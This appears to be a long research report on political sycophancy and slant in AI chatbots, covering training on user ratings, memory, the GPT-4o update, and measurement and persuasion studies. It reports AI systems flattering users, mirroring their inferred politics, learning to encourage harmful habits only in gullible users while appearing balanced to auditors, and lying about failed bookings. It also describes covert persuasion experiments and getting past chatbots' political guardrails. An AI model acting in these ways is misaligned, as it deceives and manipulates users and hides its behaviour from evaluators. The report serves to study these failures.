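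Meta counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of answers that a new user hearted was associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. This doesn't prove that pleasing answers keep users, because people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and be more likely to return.

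Han and colleagues caution that retention is hard to train on directly because it is a long-term result that may have little to do with any particular answer. They chose hearts partly because hearts are linked to retention. Across ten earlier versions of the model, the score from their heart model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and they suggest using the score to block releases that would please users less. Retention includes people who never press a button, but it doesn't distinguish users who return for good answers from those who return for flattering ones.

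### Memory

Memory changes a chatbot's answers for one person without using a reward or changing the model's weights. The app saves notes about the user, or keeps earlier conversations, and places them before the next question, much as an operator places a system prompt. The notes over-represent whatever the user mentioned, so they may make someone who once asked for help with a speech at a gun club look more conservative than they are.

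Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. They then had several models answer new questions with and without this material. Giving the models a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable personal advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

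The students also rated political explanations from two models. The explanations reflected a student's views more closely only if the model had inferred those views at least somewhat accurately. GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71 percent of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. The difference in how closely the explanations reflected students' views was modest, at a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, and the group was small.

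In a larger test with invented users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Across 14 models, this increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content, not just to the extra text.

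### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, involved several of these routes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

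An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user insists that raising the minimum wage never causes job losses. The main signal scores an answer that explains the evidence at 1.0 and one that simply agrees at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9, respectively. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, the explanation scores higher, 1.06 to 0.87. With a weight of 0.6, the agreeing answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.12. OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

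Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

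The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release, and give users more control over the chatbot's personality. A longer account on 2 May added that OpenAI had overruled testers and that several changes had interacted. The company committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer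 a trial phase for volunteers, and announce small updates publicly.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time. The episode is good evidence that the effects of user ratings can get past a company's checks, but without such a test it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. The accounts also don't discuss political answers.

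### Political sycophancy

A model is politically sycophantic if it shifts its answers towards the user's politics. Researchers noticed this years before the GPT-4o update. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models tended to give the answer a user seemed to want, and that RLHF could make this worse. According to *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Wei and colleagues later found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic, including on political questions where the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants.

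The usual explanation, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) repeats, is that raters tend to prefer agreeable answers and the model generalises from their choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let p be the probability that the starting model endorses a user's false belief. For the optimal model under the usual objective, with penalty weight β,

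change in p = p · (1 − p) · (W₁ − W₀) / Z

W₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, W₀ is the same average over its other answers, and Z is the average over all of them. If the starting model agrees 30 percent of the time, agreeing answers all score 0.1 higher than the rest, and β is 0.1, then agreement rises to about 54 percent.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to keep training from increasing agreement. In theory, this works for false beliefs. On a contested topic, a developer would first have to decide how much agreement is too much.

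Users can also trigger political sycophancy without stating an opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy. They added either a first-person opinion or a profile of one of nine American political types, such as "Committed Conservatives". AI judges placed each comment on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

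All 13 models moved towards the politics they associated with a user's profile. Across profiles, the gap between Kimi K2.5's largest moves to the right and to the left was 15.8 points, but when users stated an opinion, it moved away from that opinion. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinions than to profiles, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6 points. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi K2.5 look resistant to adopting users' politics.

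The judges found that comments left out one side's facts or arguments 9 percent of the time with no cue, 28 percent after an opinion and 20 percent after a profile. The answers to profiles looked more balanced, so users might not notice that the model had adapted to them. The scores are approximate because human and AI ratings agreed only moderately in a check of 100 responses.

### Base and aligned models compared

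*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) investigates whether this susceptibility comes from alignment training. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions, with and without a misleading cue, to the base and aligned versions of five small open models. In one of the seven kinds of cue, the user claims to believe a wrong answer. Others include irrelevant facts and a fake earlier reply from the model. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

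| Model family | Flips, base version | Flips, aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developers used earlier aligned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it.

The researchers then looked inside the models. For each kind of cue, they averaged the model's internal state over the cases where it flipped, and subtracted the average for the cases where it resisted:

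d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

m₁ is the average internal state when the model flips its answer, m₀ is the average when it resists the cue, and d is the direction between them, scaled to length 1. Subtracting a multiple of d from an aligned model's internal state corrected 7 to 20 percent of its flipped answers, while subtracting a random direction corrected under 5 percent. The direction d therefore helps cause the flips.

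To compare versions, Gupta and colleagues measured how well such a direction separates cases where the model flipped its answer from cases where it resisted the cue on new questions, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Aligned models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above random directions. In the four base models other than Qwen, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to the score from the question alone. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies the direction three- to fivefold and reorients it so that it affects answers.

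That multiple is rough because it compares two measurements with different baselines and averages over different kinds of cues. For a user's stated belief, the cue closest to political sycophancy, the base models already showed a gain of 0.17, compared with about 0.33 above chance in the aligned versions, so the amplification is closer to twofold.

OLMo 2's developers also released the versions between the base and final models, which show when the flips increased. The share of flips among questions the model could answer rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent after training on example answers, before any preference data was used. The choices of raters or users therefore can't explain most of the change in this model. All of these questions had right answers, so the study doesn't establish that political sycophancy develops in the same way.

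### Learning which users to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the simulated users asked political questions whose wording revealed their opinions, and they rewarded agreement. The chatbot was sycophantic from the start, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

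The researchers also tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, 2 percent of users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were easily led. The chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

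Williams and colleagues did not repeat the 2 percent test with political questions. If the result holds for politics, a chatbot could flatter the few partisans who reward it and stay balanced with everyone else, including auditors. Standard sycophancy tests often failed to detect the trained models' behavior. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In another setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, it tried to talk users out of the trip after filtering was added.

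These users were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to be exploitable. Evidence from real users is less dramatic. Meta's heart experiment confirms that a model can learn tricks from users' clicks, though the farewells it learned were harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or make personal decisions for them. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The paper adds that this may partly reflect users' real wish to defer to the model.

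Dropping user ratings would not entirely remove sycophancy, because AI graders can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics for 20 attractive values, which they chose as likely to favour sycophancy. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After training, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under rubrics that favoured the opposite values.

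### Respect for choice or flattery

If a chatbot remembers that a user is conservative and opens its answer on gun control with the right to self-defence, defenders of personalisation can say it has respected the user's priorities, as a good adviser would. They can also argue that people choose their newspapers, and that a company imposes its own default on everyone if it refuses to adapt its chatbot. OpenAI made a similar argument after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, writing that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference".

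Critics can point out that training for satisfaction suits a company's commercial interests, as Williams and colleagues note, and that users who give more hearts are more likely to return. A user whose chatbot has quietly adapted may also take its answer for a neutral one, whereas someone who buys a conservative newspaper knows its slant. The model may even adapt to views the user does not hold. A gun owner who supports stricter background checks could get the views that the model associates with gun owners, as happened with the profiles in the experiment by Fu and colleagues.

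Much of the disagreement over mirroring users' political views concerns consent. Mirroring is easiest to defend when the user has asked for a perspective, and OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec allows it in political answers only then. But if users give more thumbs-up to answers that match their unstated politics, training on those ratings rewards the model for inferring their politics, which the specification forbids.

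Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when the chatbot needs to correct or disagree with the user. This would help keep an estimate of job losses the same for a Democrat and a Republican, but it would not settle whether the chatbot should begin with low-paid workers for the Democrat and small businesses for the Republican. Jain and colleagues observe that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive requires a value judgement, so the company must make it or leave it to the user.

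## Measuring political slant and its effect on users

To judge how far a chatbot adapts to its users, researchers first need to know how it answers someone it knows nothing about. They have measured this in several ways, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Eight months later, the Washington Post journalist Kevin Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that 80 percent of an OpenAI model's answers to political questions gave only left-leaning arguments. The two tests used different questions and counted different things as bias, but that doesn't explain the whole gap.

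### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

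Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force a choice. When Röttger and colleagues gave the test without such prompts, four of the ten models they tried never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time. Of 100 invalid answers they read, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals. This supports Tam's objection to agree-or-disagree questionnaires, because a researcher who forces a choice is measuring something the model would not normally do.

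How the researchers forced a choice also mattered. Llama 2 models picked an option when told to reply only with its label, but stopped when the researchers added that they would otherwise lose their jobs. Small changes in wording also had large effects. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Rewording the question moved its overall position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

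Röttger and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model express an opinion in free text, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that the questionnaire format encourages agreement. If a model agrees with whatever it reads, its measured political position depends on how the test's designers phrased their statements.

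Questionnaires still have some value. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording, although how far they leaned varied. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent way to compare millions of answers, which would be impractical with essays, and cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The test is therefore reasonable for tracking many versions of a model under identical conditions, but it's a poor guide to what a user will read.

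Tests made for voters give similar results and have the same weakness. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that several popular models came out at the centre or to the left of it on a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Most had guardrails against taking sides, but these were easy to get around except in Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. A quiz result may therefore reflect how a chatbot answers after the tester has bypassed part of its training.

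A single left-right score can hide differences between topics. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models with unpublished weights scored markedly more progressive on cultural issues than open-weight models, and it recommends measuring several dimensions separately.

### Equal help for opposing requests

Anthropic measures even-handedness with pairs of opposing requests. One request might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. The set published in November 2025 has 1,350 pairs, which cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analysis. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for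 the other would get a low score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result, so the five- or six-point gap between the Claude models and GPT-5 may not come from training alone.

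The company also counts refusals and answers that acknowledge opposing views. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same. A model can score as even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays or by adding the same number of objections to both.

To check Claude's grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed those cases by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagree. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats a polite but empty reply. The two graders' even-handedness scores were highly correlated across the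 models (0.86), but that figure is based on only six models.

The test is narrower than its name suggests. Most of the requests already specify a side, so they show how well the model serves people who know what they want, but much less about what it tells someone who is undecided. Anthropic also notes that the test covers single answers, mostly on American politics, and weights every topic equally regardless of how much the public cares about it.

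### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI designed its October 2025 test to resemble ordinary use. The test has about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the most conservative version, the user claims that the country is being invaded and suggests using the military.

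In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning perfectly objective. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when several are legitimate, and refusing without a valid reason. This catches faults that paired requests can miss. A model that flattered angry liberals and angry conservatives equally could pass a test of equal treatment, but this grader would penalise both answers.

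The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the standard in its Model Spec did not score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did. The most common faults were voicing opinions, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's emotion.

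The estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 comes from applying the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT answers. Most of these have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is lower than it would be for political answers alone. OpenAI doesn't report what share is political, but Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's answers were political, one in 10,000 answers overall would be about 0.17 percent of the political ones. That is still far below the Post's 80 percent, so the rarity of political questions explains little of the difference.

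OpenAI wrote the standard, the questions and the reference answers, and used its own model for the grading. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that the details don't match the company's talk of objectivity. Two of the five faults concern how the model treats the user's stance, and a model could avoid both and still present facts selectively.

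AI graders may also be unreliable at recognising slant. The models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of "Far Left" content and only 2 percent of "Far Right" content. A grader with these weaknesses could label a balanced answer left-leaning and miss a right-wing slant in another.

### Human judgements of direct answers

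The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured perceived slant by having 10,007 Americans compare pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 evaluations. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers saw almost every model as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

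Because Democrats saw the slant too, Republican resentment of technology companies cannot explain the result. Much like Stray's proposal of equal approval, the method also does not require a definition of neutrality. But readers may not notice what an answer leaves out, or may see slant in an accurate statement. Readers in a country with a different political middle could also rate the same answer differently.

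The Post reused the researchers' questions for its test in June 2026 but cut the answers to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent, Grok 4.3 in 40 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 percent. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent. Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

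The Post asked each question five times to check that the answers were stable, and an AI classifier's classifications matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases. The 30-word limit is a more serious problem. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more room for context, although Gemini presented both sides within the limit. The earlier study allowed longer answers and also found OpenAI's models the most slanted and Gemini the most neutral, though it tested older versions. The limit therefore probably doesn't explain the models' ranking, though it may have inflated the percentages.

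Another drawback of counting sides is that it rewards balance on every question. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the economy. The Post counted this answer as balanced, but many people would call it false balance. The Decoder similarly objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A defender of the Post's approach could point to the death penalty, a question that no scientific consensus settles. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades.

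### One question in two tests

*Citizens United* is a 2010 Supreme Court decision that loosened restrictions on corporate spending in elections. When the Post asked about it, GPT-5.5 said the decision should be overturned, while Claude and Gemini each presented opposing perspectives. Under the Post's method, GPT-5.5's answer counts as left-leaning only.

A paired test would request one essay arguing that the Court should overturn the decision and another arguing that it should not. If GPT-5.5 wrote a strong essay about the influence of wealthy donors and an equally strong one about free speech, the grader would correctly mark the pair as even-handed. The model could still favor one side, just as a lawyer can write good briefs for either client and still have an opinion about who should win.

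Results for whole models show the same thing. The Political Consistency Training paper ran Anthropic's paired prompts on three of the models in the Post's test.

| Model | Even-handedness on paired prompts | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 40% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are almost equally fair in helping people who have chosen a side, but they answer direct questions very differently. Grok does worst on the paired prompts but beats GPT-5.5 on direct questions. Grok's score of 53 percent is far below the 96 percent that Anthropic found for Grok 4, an older model that it tested with xAI's system prompt. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

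The Post's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI's list of faults includes one-sided coverage and opinions that the model presents as its own, so its grader should also have flagged the answer on *Citizens United*. OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's findings. The Post used the programming interface (API), which bypasses the instructions and other layers that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT, and it tested a newer model than OpenAI did in 2025. Its questions also called for a verdict, whereas many of the political questions people ask ChatGPT may be requests for facts, such as how a bill would change a tax. Running OpenAI's grader on the Post's answers, and having the Post's reporter classify answers from ChatGPT itself, could help narrow down the cause of the discrepancy.

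Researchers can also get a very different number by combining criteria. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots. It found that 90 percent of their answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90 percent is a poor measure of slant because it combines all three kinds of failure, and nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. The paired scores are more relevant to a campaign that wants speeches, while a voter who wants a briefing would learn more from the answers to direct questions.

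### Later models

Scores on the paired test have since come close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with it in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October the company reported scores of 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run website.

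The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind the 99 percent figure, so it ran its own small test, giving 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and using a grader from outside Anthropic. The two models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of unevenness in the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than in Claude's answers to the one pair it retested.

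A sample of 36 pairs is too small to confirm a score of 99 percent. A model that was even-handed on only 92 percent of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty. Several models also score 99 percent, so the test is no longer much use for telling them apart. GPT-5.5's results show that a model can score highly and still give one-sided answers to direct questions.

### Persuasion in experiments

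A slanted answer affects politics only if it changes what somebody thinks or does. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot told to persuade them. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials with voters in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The conversations even swayed some people with strong party loyalties, such as Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris.

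*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, did research in advance and could win £1,000. This seems to have been mainly because the systems could supply so much information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

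This matters for slant as well as for deliberate persuasion. If people are persuaded mostly by information, a model that supplies more facts for one side could move users even though nobody told it to persuade them. Argyle et al. (2025) found that tailoring messages to the reader, or letting people interact with the AI, was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. Most ordinary one-sided answers are single generic messages, which is a reason to take them seriously.

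The effect of slant may also depend on whether it matches the user's views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI about topics like housing and immigration reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they increased it. A left-leaning chatbot might therefore weaken conservatives' confidence more than it strengthens progressives'.

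All these experiments ensure that the persuasive conversation happens, but outside a study a person has to raise the subject and keep reading. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli accepts that AI systems beat the best human persuaders in studies but finds no evidence of comparable effects outside them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the app for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a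 regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it, and because a chatbot could bring it up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the app for everyone. By the end, 60 percent had seen basic income mentioned at least once.

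Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The covert chatbot changed the vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21. The covert chatbot's effect on the vote is not statistically distinguishable from zero (the plausible range is −1.6 to 3.7 points), although its effect on the full opinion scale narrowly passed the researchers' test for significance.

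Low exposure explains part of the difference. Being assigned the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received at least one argument for its side by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is twice the original figure but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People who received more of the covert arguments did not change their minds more.

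The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, though this group was not randomly chosen. The lasting difference between open and covert persuasion is therefore probably smaller than 21 to 1.

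A side experiment in the same study is closer to ordinary slant. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a more positive view of social media and others a balanced account of the pros and cons. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question the user has raised can thus have a much larger effect than an argument inserted into a conversation about something else.

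Users partly noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have a large effect, which would make the persuasion easier to catch and might drive customers away. They add that a broader left-wing or right-wing slant would give auditors more chances to detect it because it would change answers on many subjects.

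That argument is stronger for a company with a hidden plan than for a slant that is already public. Researchers have repeatedly found that leading models lean left, and people continue to use them. The experiment may also overstate or understate how much a model can shift opinions. Opinions on abortion would probably be harder to change than opinions on basic income, but a company could train a model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt. The participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

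### How often users ask about politics

The effect on the public depends on how often people ask chatbots about politics. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The share rose as the midterms approached. On Election Day, about 10 percent of conversations touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

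Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In less prominent contests, including judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters in these contests often have few other sources of information, so a one-sided answer may influence them more than it would in a presidential race. The slant tests concentrate on national issues such as immigration and healthcare, so a model could score 99 percent on them and still describe one candidate for county judge more favorably than another.

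## Whether slant comes from pretraining or alignment training

Tests of finished chatbots can show that a model leans left, but not which stage of training caused the lean. To find out, researchers put the same questions to a base model and to the aligned model built from it. The two share their pretraining, so any difference between them must come from alignment training.

The method has limits, mainly because base models are bad at answering questions. When a base model's few usable answers average out to neutral, the model may have no lean, or the questions may not have revealed one. Outsiders also can't run the comparison on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies keep the weights private. Even a published base model may carry traces of alignment training, a possibility that Gupta and colleagues raise for Qwen 2.5.

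### Early comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans in a group who chose it:

Match = average of (1 − W / (N − 1))

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how many steps along the answer scale the model's probability would have to move to reproduce the group's answers. If a model always picks the first of four options and everyone in the group picks the third, W is 2 and the match is 1/3. A perfect match scores 1.

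| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (aligned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

OpenAI's base model matched the opinions of liberals and conservatives about equally well. The aligned model, text-davinci-003, matched every group worse, but the drop was twice as large for very conservative people as for very liberal ones. It also tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, higher than any large group of Americans gave him. OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than the one in this comparison, so alignment training may not explain the whole difference.

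David Rozado reached a similar result with political questionnaires in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). Base models scored near the centre, and a lean appeared only in models trained on example answers. Rozado also moved models to chosen parts of the political spectrum with modest extra training, which shows that alignment training can create a lean. But he did not conclude that it usually does, and he warned against taking the results as evidence that companies created a lean deliberately.

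A follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), justified his caution. Questionnaires again placed base models near the centre, but three other methods found a very mild left lean. Base models often answer questionnaires incoherently, and random answers could hide a weak preference.

### Seven models and their home countries

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares base and aligned versions of seven small open-weight models, each from a different company. Llama 3 and Gemma 4 are American, Mistral 7B is French, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, GLM 4 and Yi 1.5 are Chinese. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft in its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the crew entered it by mistake.

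The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent tried 28 pairs of countries in both orders. For their main results they kept the 31 scenarios in which models usually answered the two questions consistently. They then calculated how far each model favoured China:

Score = log P(letter for China) − log P(letter for the other country)

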